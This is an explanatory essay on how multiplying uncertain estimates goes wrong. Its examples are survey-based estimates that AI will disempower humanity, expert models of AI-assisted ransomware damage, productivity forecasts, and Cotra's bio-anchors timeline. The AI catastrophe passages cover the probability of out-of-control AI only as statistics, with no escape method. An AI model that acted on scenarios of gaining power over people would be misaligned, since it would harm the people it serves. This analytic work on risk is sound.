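| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked for the overall risk directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

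Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent at random separately for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers. The arithmetic mean of the results was 9.65%. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or above. Froolow preferred to summarise the results by the geometric mean of the odds, which was 1.6%, and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

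The results cluster at the low end because one low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers can't offset it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and a final step at 100% leaves that unchanged. The 1.6% figure therefore depends heavily on the lowest answers. When Froolow dropped the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each question, the figure rose to about 7%.

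### Which number to act on

Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that the risk of some disaster is 2% and a one-in-four chance that it is 42%. The median is 2% and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 4.7%, but the probability of the disaster is the mean, 12%. If the disaster would cost 100 and a precaution that prevents it costs 6, someone who acted on the median or the geometric mean would skip the precaution and lose 12 on average to save 6. For a decision that has to be made now, the risk is 12%, even though most of the probability lies on the lower value.

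Froolow replied that the spread matters for a different reason, using the example of someone buying a house with a 10% yearly chance of fire. A builder then explains that one electrician's houses have a 50% chance and all the others 1%. The buyer's average risk hasn't changed, but now it is worth finding out who did the wiring. In the example above, there would be nothing to find out if the risk were 12% for certain. But someone who could learn whether it was 2% or 42% before deciding would buy the precaution only in the second case. The average cost would fall from 6 to 3, so the information is worth up to 3.

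This is a good argument for studying the spread, but the simulation measures how much people's opinions differ, which is not the same as how much the risk differs between the worlds we might be in. Each respondent gave a single number per step. One who says 50% may think the outcome is a matter of luck, while another who says 50% may think it is either almost certain or almost impossible, depending on a fact that researchers could discover.

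The survey is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Most of the gap between the experts' product and the product for all respondents comes from one step, whether an AI with some power would go on to disempower humanity. Froolow recommended more research on whether people could contain such an AI, which makes sense whichever average one prefers.

### Pooling two forecasters

Forecasters also disagree about how to combine several people's probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% means odds of 0.25. One way to pool two forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together, and convert it back to a probability.

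Suppose a pessimist and an optimist fill in a six-step chain. The pessimist gives every step 90% and the optimist gives every step 40%, so their products are 53% and 0.4%. There are at least four reasonable-looking ways to combine them:

| Method | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the two products | 26.8% |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the two products | 6.4% |
| Arithmetic mean at each step, then multiply | 7.5% |
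| Geometric mean of the odds at each step, then multiply | 12.8% |

One argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose a discovery is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. This multiplies everyone's odds by four, and the geometric mean gives 21.5% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 59% if the forecasters pool before updating, but 42% if they update before pooling.

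That objection to the arithmetic mean does not apply if the average represents uncertainty about which forecaster is right. The pessimist thought the discovery more likely than the optimist did, so the pessimist should get more weight once the discovery is made. With the correct weights, 72% for the pessimist and 28% for the optimist, the second method also gives 59%.

The better choice therefore depends on why the forecasters differ. The geometric mean works better when forecasters share a general picture but have seen different evidence. Its supporters cite two large comparisons on resolved questions in which it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. The arithmetic mean works better when forecasters hold rival theories, only one of which can be right. Disagreements about AI catastrophe look more like the second case, because optimists and pessimists often have different ideas of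 how AI will develop.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to probabilities near zero. If one forecaster says 50% and another says one in a million, the geometric mean is 0.1%. If the second says 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the first says. Froolow had to change answers of 0% to 1% before calculating the geometric mean.

### What shuffling the respondents does

The third row of the table, 7.5%, is also the mean that Froolow's method would give for these two forecasters. If a simulation picks one of them at random for each step, a typical run takes about three steps from each, and the median result is 4.7%. The pessimist's 53% comes up in only one run in 64. Most runs combine pessimism about some steps with optimism about others, which neither forecaster does. Picking one forecaster for the whole run instead gives 53% half of the time and 0.4% the other half, with a mean of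 26.8%. Picking a forecaster separately for each step therefore makes the spread much narrower and the mean much lower.

Shuffling answers between respondents is harmless if each person's answers to different questions are independent. Froolow checked the correlations, found more of them than chance would produce, and judged them too weak to matter much. But multiplying each respondent's own six answers and averaging the products gave 17.3%, compared with 9.65% with shuffling. The geometric mean of the odds changed much less, from 1.6% to 2.3%. Correlation had the same effect in the compute forecast, where it raised the mean but not the median. Froolow accepted that independent sampling might have roughly halved the estimate, but thought this tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

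Most of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from switching between averages, though Froolow described it as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. The 18.7% comes from multiplying the geometric means of the odds at each step. Multiplying the arithmetic means instead gives 9.7%, about the same as the simulation's mean. The rest of the drop, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from summarising the 5,000 results by a geometric mean. For betting or planning, the survey's best probability is the 17.3%, which is calculated by keeping each person's answers together and averaging over who might be right. It is also closer than 9.7% or 1.6% to the 23.2% that people gave when asked directly.

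The conclusion that we probably live in a low-risk world also depends on whether the model multiplies the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival. If someone listed six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control, and people's answers varied just as much, most of the simulation's results would show a low chance of survival. Froolow agreed that the model's structure deserved as much attention as its numbers, and tested one part of that structure in a second essay.

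### Adding dates to the chain

Froolow entered the second essay in the same Open Philanthropy contest as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step chain. Carlsmith's chain models only whether each step happens. Froolow changed it so that the result depended on which of three outcomes came first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to the problem of making AI do what people intend, or an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war. The simulation fixed the step probabilities at their means and drew the dates at random from the survey answers.

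The estimated risk from out-of-control AI was 9.8% without the dates and 6.7% with them. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060, so a model that used only the median dates would always place the solution too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first.

As a toy example, suppose the best guesses are 2056 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the solution comes first 43% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because fast AI progress would bring both dates forward, that falls to 34%. If they are perfectly correlated, the solution never comes first.

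Unlike the 1.6%, the 6.7% is an ordinary probability, so the change from 9.8% would matter to someone placing a bet. But the danger may not really be a third lower. Some of the probability moved to other disasters that happen before AI can cause one. Some respondents had probably also allowed for a timely solution in their step probabilities, in which case the model counts it twice. Froolow also found that inventing the technology in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to find a solution, and this finding is probably more robust.

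There is also a version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, Lumina's modelling software, which lets users replace a fixed probability with a range.

### Models of AI misuse

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, observe that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect dependence between the probabilities. Several of them, working at the organisation SaferAI, tried to do better in nine models of cyberattacks. For each type of attack, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate

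yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting the files. Murray and colleagues estimated each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, and then for attackers with AI systems of increasing ability.

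For one of the models, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates in a Delphi study: they worked alone, discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates, each consisting of a best guess, a low value, a high value and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the low and high values. Because this takes weeks, Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts and estimate the factors for all nine models.

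They linked the factors in a Bayesian network, a model that specifies which uncertain quantities depend on which others. Here the factors depend on how well the attacker's AI does on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, so many of them rise together if the AI is more capable. In each run, the simulation also takes all the factors from a single expert, which avoids Froolow's shuffling.

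This does not capture all the dependence. Once the simulation has chosen an expert and a test score, it draws the factors separately, so it ignores the possibility that the expert's errors are all in the same direction. And if all the experts overrate what success on a hacking test implies for real attacks, sampling one expert at a time doesn't help.

The conditional probabilities may also be flawed. Murray and colleagues asked for the chance of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, and argued that this was enough because an attack fails if any step fails. That works if experts took the success of the previous step to mean that all earlier steps had succeeded too. If they considered only the previous step, their estimates did not fully account for the earlier successes. In the earlier example of five steps in favourable or unfavourable conditions, the correct probability that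 all five succeed was 29.6%. Conditioning each step only on the one before gives 60% for the first and 75% for each of the others, which multiply to only 19%.

The results are very uncertain, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. In the ransomware model, the mean of the human experts' distribution for total damage lies above its 75th percentile. In a log-normal distribution, the mean is that high only if the 90% range extends to at least 9 times above and below the median, which is about as wide as the range of the four-factor compute forecast. The experts' distributions also had longer tails when the hypothetical AI was more capable. No single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in the total, so better data on any one of them would help only a little.

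Some experts seemed much better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues reasoned that an expert whose best guess is far from the group's should give a wider range. For each expert, they measured the correlation between distance from the group and width of range. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. They point out that agreeing with the group doesn't make an expert accurate, since all nine could be wrong.

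The language model's probability estimates differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if three factors are each 70% lower, their product is 37 times lower. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the damage was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

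The language model's ranges were also narrower, which helped produce an odd result. In the models of espionage by leading states and of ransomware attacks on large companies, AI at its 2025 level appeared to reduce the expected damage. This was partly because the language model predicted that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges were also often narrower and more symmetric than those for the world without AI, and narrowing a range that is skewed toward high values lowers its mean. For example, if a log-normal factor's 90% range shrinks from a factor of 10 either way to a factor of 3, its mean falls by about half although its median stays the same. If that happened to four independent factors, the expected damage would fall about twentyfold. To avoid mistaking this for an effect of AI, a forecaster comparing two scenarios should compare the medians as well as the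 means, and should ask for a reason whenever the range for the less familiar scenario is narrower.

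## Forecasting adoption and economic effects

Economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity also multiply a handful of uncertain numbers. They usually want the change in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. By Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978, the gain in TFP is roughly the saving on each task times that task's share of the economy's costs, added up over all tasks. Nobody has good figures for every task, so most forecasters multiply four averages instead:

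TFP gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those where using it pays × labour cost saved per task × labour's share of costs

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to forecast the effect over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace where the inputs came from. Acemoglu took 19.9% as the share of tasks AI can do, from a study rating which tasks language models could speed up considerably. The next input, 23%, came from a study estimating how often US firms would save money by using computer vision at current prices. The saving of 27% was the average of two early experiments, one with customer service agents and one on writing tasks. Labour's share was 57%. The product of the four numbers is 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

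### How the same formula gives different totals

Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula and labour share but raised the other three inputs. They raised the share of tasks exposed to AI to 60% (a factor of 3), the share of those tasks where AI is profitable to 50% (a factor of 2.2), and the cost saving to 40% (a factor of 1.5). The result is 6.8% over ten years, nearly ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

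Later forecasts changed the inputs further. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) added up savings task by task, using Claude's estimates of how long the work in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaced Acemoglu's 27% with a projection from experiments on how much more people get done as models grow. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) worked out three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

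| Forecast | Tasks AI can do | Share where people use it | Saving per task | Labour's share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Anthropic | tasks seen in the sample | 100% | about 80% of the time | 60% | 11% in ten years |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 19.9% | left out | 175% more output | 57% | 20% in ten years |
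| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (26% of cost) | 60% | 0.7% by 2030 |
| Same, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (36% of cost) | 60% | 3.2% by 2030 |
| Same, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (55% of cost) | 60% | 14% by 2030 |

Forecasters also report different measures of productivity. Anthropic's headline figure of 1.8 percentage points a year was for labour productivity, or output per hour, which rises by more than TFP because companies also invest in more equipment. The equivalent TFP figure is 1.08 points, about 15 times Acemoglu's 0.07. Haskel and Corrado give a range of 0.12 to 3.5 points a year for published forecasts of labour productivity. The 0.12 is Acemoglu's TFP forecast converted to labour productivity (0.07 ÷ 0.57).

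The OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief reached an estimate in between. In *Miracle or Myth?*, they combined savings and exposure with likely adoption rates, and used a model of industries that buy from one another. They estimated 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, and their revised paper (2025) raised the range to 0.3 to 0.9.

Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by multiplying all their low inputs together, and then all their high ones. If the inputs were independent, and the low and high values were the ends of 90% ranges, the range for the product would be only 0.11 to 0.72. The wider range is more sensible because better AI would raise all the inputs together. But they wrongly call their main estimate of 0.68 a median. It uses the highest saving in their range and nearly the highest share of tasks, and the middle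 of their range on a logarithmic scale is about 0.29.

Their inputs may also describe different sets of tasks. The 60% comes from a study with a much broader definition of exposure than the one behind Acemoglu's 19.9%, and a broader definition probably includes tasks where AI helps less. Suppose AI does 20% of tasks well and another 40% only partly, and that using it is cost-effective for half of the first group and a fifth of the second. AI is then cost-effective for 30% of the exposed tasks, not 50%, and the ten-year gain falls from 6.8% to 4.1%. The cost-effective share has to be estimated for the same tasks that count as exposed, just as each step in a chain has to be conditional on the earlier ones.

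### What counts as a saving

Someone who finishes a task in 40% less time produces 67% more per hour. The percentage of time saved and the percentage gain in hourly output are close when the savings are small, but far apart when they are large. Acemoglu's 27% averages a 14% rise in output and a 40% cut in time, which is a small inconsistency. The 175% in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* is a bigger problem, because a cost can't fall by more than 100%. A 175% rise in output per hour would cut the cost per unit by 64%.

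The right number for the formula depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift towards tasks that become cheaper. With an elasticity of 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. With an elasticity of 1, each task keeps its share of spending, and the right number is the natural logarithm of the factor by which output per hour rises. The full 175% is correct only with an elasticity of 2, when spending on the cheaper tasks grows as fast as productivity in them. With the other inputs unchanged, the ten-year gain is 8% if the elasticity is 0, 12% if it is 1 and 20% if it is 2.

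The calculation also leaves out the share of tasks where using AI pays. Putting Acemoglu's 23% back in would reduce 20% to under 5%.

Anthropic's 2025 estimate used logarithms, so it assumed an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1. In a report on data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) tried other values within each occupation. The estimated gain in labour productivity fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9 with an elasticity of 0.5, and rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 with an elasticity of 1.5. The usual formula leaves out the elasticity, yet changing it can change the estimate threefold. Low values describe jobs with bottlenecks. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still spends as many hours in the classroom. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that estimates run from below 1 to above 1.

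### Multiplying averages over tasks that differ

The formula has another weakness that would remain even if every average were exactly right. Suppose the economy has two equally large groups of tasks. In one, people use AI 40% of the time and it saves 50% of the cost. In the other, AI would save 10% but nobody uses it.

| | Adoption | Saving | Adoption × saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of tasks | 40% | 50% | 20% |
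| Second half of tasks | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 20% | 30% | 10% |

Multiplying average adoption by average saving gives 6%, but the true saving is 10%. The estimate is too low because people adopt AI where it saves the most.

To see how large the error is in general, write each task's adoption as the average plus a deviation, and do the same for its saving. When the two are multiplied and averaged over all tasks, the deviations on their own average to zero, and only their product remains:

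average of (adoption × saving) = average adoption × average saving + covariance

The covariance is the average, over all tasks, of the deviation in adoption times the deviation in saving. Here the first half of tasks is 20 points above average on both, and the second half 20 points below on both. The covariance is therefore 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which is exactly the gap between 6% and 10%. Another version shows how many times too low the answer is:

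true value ÷ product of averages = 1 + correlation × relative spread of adoption × relative spread of saving

The relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the average. In the example, adoption has a relative spread of 1 and saving has a relative spread of 0.67. They are perfectly correlated, so the true value is 1.67 times the product of the averages. The error is large when adoption is very uneven, as it usually is early in a technology's spread.

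Here the forecaster could know every average exactly and still get the wrong answer. In the compute forecast, by contrast, correlation between uncertain factors left the median unchanged and widened the range.

The covariance is negative when one factor tends to be low where the other is high. Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on easy tasks and succeeds at 90% of them, while on hard tasks it saves 90% and succeeds at 30%. If half the tasks are hard, the average saving is 70% and the average success rate is 60%. Multiplying these averages gives 42%, but the true figure is 36%, the average of 45% for easy tasks and 27% for hard ones.

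Anthropic's data show this pattern in a mild form. Claude speeds up tasks that need 12 years of schooling about ninefold and tasks that need 16 years about twelvefold, but its success rate falls from 70% on tasks needing less than a high school education to 66% on college-level ones. When Anthropic multiplied each task's saving by that task's success rate, the estimated gain in labour productivity fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2. Success rates vary so little that multiplying 1.8 by the average rate would have given nearly the same result. Among customers who use Claude through their own software, success drops more steeply, from about 60% on tasks under an hour to 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the estimate falls to 1.0.

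Wages can cause the same kind of error. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, people used Claude in February 2026 for work in occupations that pay an average of $47.90 an hour, compared with $37.30 for all US workers. If AI handled 10% of working hours with that mix of occupations, it would handle nearly 13% of the wage bill, which is the share the formula uses.

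### What happens when adoption spreads

Forecasters do not need a covariance term if they average the saving only over the work that people actually do with AI. In the example with two groups of tasks, that average is 50%, and 20% × 50% gives the correct 10%. Korinek and colleagues define their inputs this way, so their product is exact.

But the average saving among users changes as use spreads. If adoption in the example's second group rises from zero to 40%, average adoption doubles to 40%. A forecaster who still assumes a 50% saving per user will predict an overall saving of 20%. The true figure is 12%, because the new users save only 10% each.

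Anthropic's 2025 estimate is open to this objection. People bring Claude the work they expect it to do well, and the calculation then applies the measured saving to every instance of that type of task in the US economy. The estimate also depends heavily on which tasks are counted. In the 2026 report, Anthropic counted a task only if it came up in at least 200 of a million conversations. Including every task that came up at least 15 times would have raised the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 5, but a few people trying AI on a task is weak evidence that everyone will soon use it for that task.

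### Inputs from early studies

The formula covers ten years, but most of its inputs describe AI at the time of the study. Aghion and Bunel criticise the 23% because holding it constant means assuming that AI won't get cheaper to use. If computing costs fall 22% a year, as they had been doing, the share of tasks where computer vision is cost-effective rises to about 50% in ten years. If costs fall 50% a year, it rises to about 80%. Changing only this input would raise Acemoglu's forecast from 0.7% to 1.5% or 2.4%, respectively.

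Better models would raise the other inputs too, because they can do more tasks, save more time on each and fail less often. If a study measured all its inputs in 2023, they would all now be too low. Aghion and Bunel's range allows for cheaper computing, but its highest saving is 40%, roughly what the early experiments found. Anthropic's estimate assumes that models don't improve, so Anthropic says it should not be read as a prediction.

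The early estimates of savings may also be too high. Acemoglu argued that the first experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and that later gains would come from harder ones, and cut the ten-year forecast to a little over 0.5%. Claude's estimates of time saved leave out most of the work people do after the conversation, such as checking and correcting the results. Randomised trials have usually found smaller savings than Claude's 80%. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some in which AI slowed people down. On a logarithmic scale, a saving of 26% is less than a fifth as large as one of 80%, so using it instead would reduce Anthropic's 1.8 points a year to about 0.3.

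These errors partly offset each other, but nobody knows by how much. The trials tested older models, so some of the gap between 26% and 80% may be real progress. A forecaster could model that progress by starting the saving at the trial results and letting it grow at an uncertain rate. Korinek and colleagues do something similar. In their extreme scenario, the saving starts at 0.45 on the logarithmic scale in mid-2026 and reaches 0.80 by 2030, while in their modest scenario it stays at 0.30.

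Companies may take a long time to adopt AI even after it becomes profitable. Aghion and Bunel point out that the productivity gains from electricity arrived about thirty years after its invention. Factory owners had arranged their machines around a central drive shaft, and most of the gain came only when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the building. A formula that counts a task as soon as AI becomes profitable for it leaves out this delay. Aghion and Bunel think the delay is nearly over for AI, since companies have been working with machine learning since the 1990s. Counting thirty years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would instead put the gains in the 2050s.

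Changing the inputs cannot add effects that the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, makes this its main objection, arguing that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the channels that matter most. The most important of these may be faster research. Korinek and colleagues include it and find that it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical work still limits the pace of research. They say this estimate is probably too low, because their model omits some ways AI could speed up its own development.

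### A demand forecast with a known outcome

Most of the period covered by the ten-year forecasts of AI's effect on productivity is still ahead, but the outcome of an older forecast about computers is known. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity and computing as a whole about 13%. They expected half of the grid to power the digital economy within a decade. They estimated electricity use in 1999 by multiplying the number of machines by the electricity each one used.

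Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the numbers later that year and concluded that the estimate of the internet's electricity use was about eight times too high. Much of the error came from the power assumed for each machine. Huber and Mills had allowed about 1,000 watts for a PC and its accessories, but a typical PC and monitor drew less than 200.

Two errors compounded to make the forecast too high. Researchers at the same laboratory later estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity, or 3% including telephone networks and the manufacture of electronics, so the starting figure of 13% was about four times too high. The forecast also assumed that computing's share would nearly quadruple in ten years. That growth would have taken 3% only to about 12%, and the share did not grow that fast. In 2010 the country's data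 centres used about 2% of its electricity.

The same outlook may have influenced both mistakes. Mills had written the study behind the article for the Greening Earth Society, a group founded by a cooperative that supplied coal to power companies.

Demand forecasts also go wrong when forecasters assume efficiency won't change. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres handled about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. Someone who had predicted the growth in computing perfectly, but assumed that each computation would keep using the same amount of electricity, would have forecast about six times the actual electricity use. Holding technology fixed has the opposite effect on forecasts of productivity gains, making them too low.

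### What the 2026 data show

Acemoglu's forecast can now be compared with about two years of data. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 people were using AI for some of the work in 14% of the economy's tasks. They put the share of work in those tasks done with AI at 10%, based on US Census Bureau surveys of how many firms use it, which makes 1.4% of all work. Multiplying this by labour's share of 60% and a saving of 0.30 to 0.45 on the logarithmic scale gives a rise in TFP of about 0.25% to 0.4% so far.

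| | Acemoglu's forecast for ten years | Estimate for mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 19.9% | 14% |
| Share where people use it | 23% | 10% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 26% to 36% |
| TFP gain | 0.7% | 0.25% to 0.4% |

On these numbers, AI has already delivered between a third and a half of the gain forecast for ten years in about a fifth of the time. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, so the forecast will probably turn out too low. All three inputs are at or ahead of a steady path to Acemoglu's values, so the error would not come from any single one. The 2026 estimate is rough, though, and its savings are assumptions based on trials and the results of the most advanced users.

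The 1.4% is itself a product of two averages. The 14% of tasks that AI can help with comes from what people do with Claude, and the 10% of firms that use AI comes from a survey. The firms that have adopted AI probably have more work that suits it. Suppose a fifth of the economy consists of businesses like software companies, where AI can help with 40% of tasks and 30% of firms use it. In the rest, AI can help with 7.5% of tasks and 5% of firms use it. The averages are still 14% and 10%, but AI is used for 2.7% of all work, nearly double the 1.4%. Multiplying the averages also overstates use in one way, because a firm that uses AI doesn't use it for every task it could.

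Other measures of adoption are far higher. Anthropic found that in 49% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36% in an earlier report. But a task counts once enough people have tried it with Claude, even if most workers still do it without AI. A forecaster who used 49% as the adoption rate in the formula would assume almost five times as much AI use as one who used the 10% figure.

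National productivity statistics can't yet settle the question. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a fund manager's note, reports that US output per hour grew 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, against an average of 2.1% since 1947. The 2026 inputs imply that AI has been adding 0.2 to 0.3 points a year to labour productivity, which is at most two-fifths of the difference between those rates. If AI does twice as much of the work as the averages suggest, it could explain most of the difference. GSFM doubts that AI has made workers much more productive, because employment barely grew in 2025 while companies spent heavily on AI equipment. This spending raises output but needs few workers, so output per hour rises even if AI saves nobody any time.

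## Checking a forecast against past errors

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check. The most closely examined is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Open Philanthropy report on biological anchors. Cotra's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was about 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the dates now discussed fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

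### Cotra's anchors and growth rates

Cotra compared the supply of effective compute with the number of operations needed to train such a system using 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew that number, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and listed several ways to count the computation that went into making a brain.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median operations needed | Weight |
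|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for the short horizon, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
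| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The medians come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* and the weights from Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). (Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.)

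For the supply of compute, Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the operations needed every 2 to 3.5 years. Each year, spending would therefore grow about 1.4-fold, computation per dollar 1.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency 1.3-fold, which multiply to 2.4-fold. The model gave about an 8% chance that someone could afford the compute by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 and in 2022 moved to 2040.

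### How fast effective compute grew

Astral Codex Ten compares these inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. Astral Codex Ten says Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth overall. In 2020 the largest model took about 10²³ operations to train, roughly twelve orders of magnitude short of what Cotra's middle anchors required. Closing that gap would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

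The 3.6 for Cotra's expectation is doubtful. It equals the measured growth in physical compute alone, and it doesn't follow from Cotra's inputs. Those inputs imply growth of about 7-fold a year until 2025, while spending was supposed to double every six months, and 2.4-fold a year afterwards. The table shows how long twelve orders of magnitude take at different rates.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
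|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | Cotra's rates after 2025 | 32 | 2052 |
| 3.6-fold | Astral Codex Ten's figure for Cotra | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.5-fold | Cotra's rates after 2025, with algorithms improving threefold | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's measurements | 12 | 2032 |

The first row matches Cotra's median partly by luck, since the division leaves out the fast start and the later ceilings. But changing only the rate for algorithms brings the date forward by 16 years, which shows how much a growth rate matters over such a distance.

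Astral Codex Ten judges that Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices, which is fair for the years up to 2025. Cotra expected growth in spending to slow sharply after that, but it hasn't yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI still put growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Cotra also didn't account for training runs getting longer, which raises compute even if a developer buys no more chips. All these errors made the forecast too slow. On Astral Codex Ten's figures, algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 in the yearly growth and everything else for a factor of 1.3. If the smaller errors had been the same size but in the opposite direction, the crossing would have taken 15 years instead of 12.

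### Why the rate for algorithms was wrong

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers from different years until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. The computation needed therefore halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

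Cotra thought this halving time was probably too short for transformative AI, because researchers can tune a program directly for one narrow test but not for a system that doesn't exist yet. She lengthened it to between 2 and 3.5 years and said that others might reasonably shorten it. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones, such as advancing the frontier of AI.

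Cotra adjusted Hernandez and Brown's estimate in the wrong direction, but most of the error was already in their estimate. On a logarithmic scale, their 1.7-fold gain is about twice as far from the measured threefold gain as it is from Cotra's 1.3-fold. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

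Hobbhahn noticed the problem in 2022 and raised the estimated rate of algorithmic progress to between 1.5-fold and 1.7-fold a year. This and several other changes gave a median forecast of 2036. He adjusted in the right direction but stopped well short of threefold, as people who adjust from an anchor tend to do. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier.

### Whether the method failed or one input

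Astral Codex Ten regards the history as good news for forecasting, because correcting two inputs, or even one, produces a forecast that would have looked remarkably good six years later. Growth in compute did drive progress, as Cotra had assumed and many critics had doubted. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into that model and got a forecast of 2030.

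But the growth rates may not explain the whole error. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a forum post that revises the same model, tests two changes separately and together. Faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Raising the estimate of what AI could already automate to 2.5% of AI research tasks cut the compute needed for full automation by almost four orders of magnitude, which alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028. On these numbers, the estimate of the compute needed was at least as wrong as the estimate of the compute supply.

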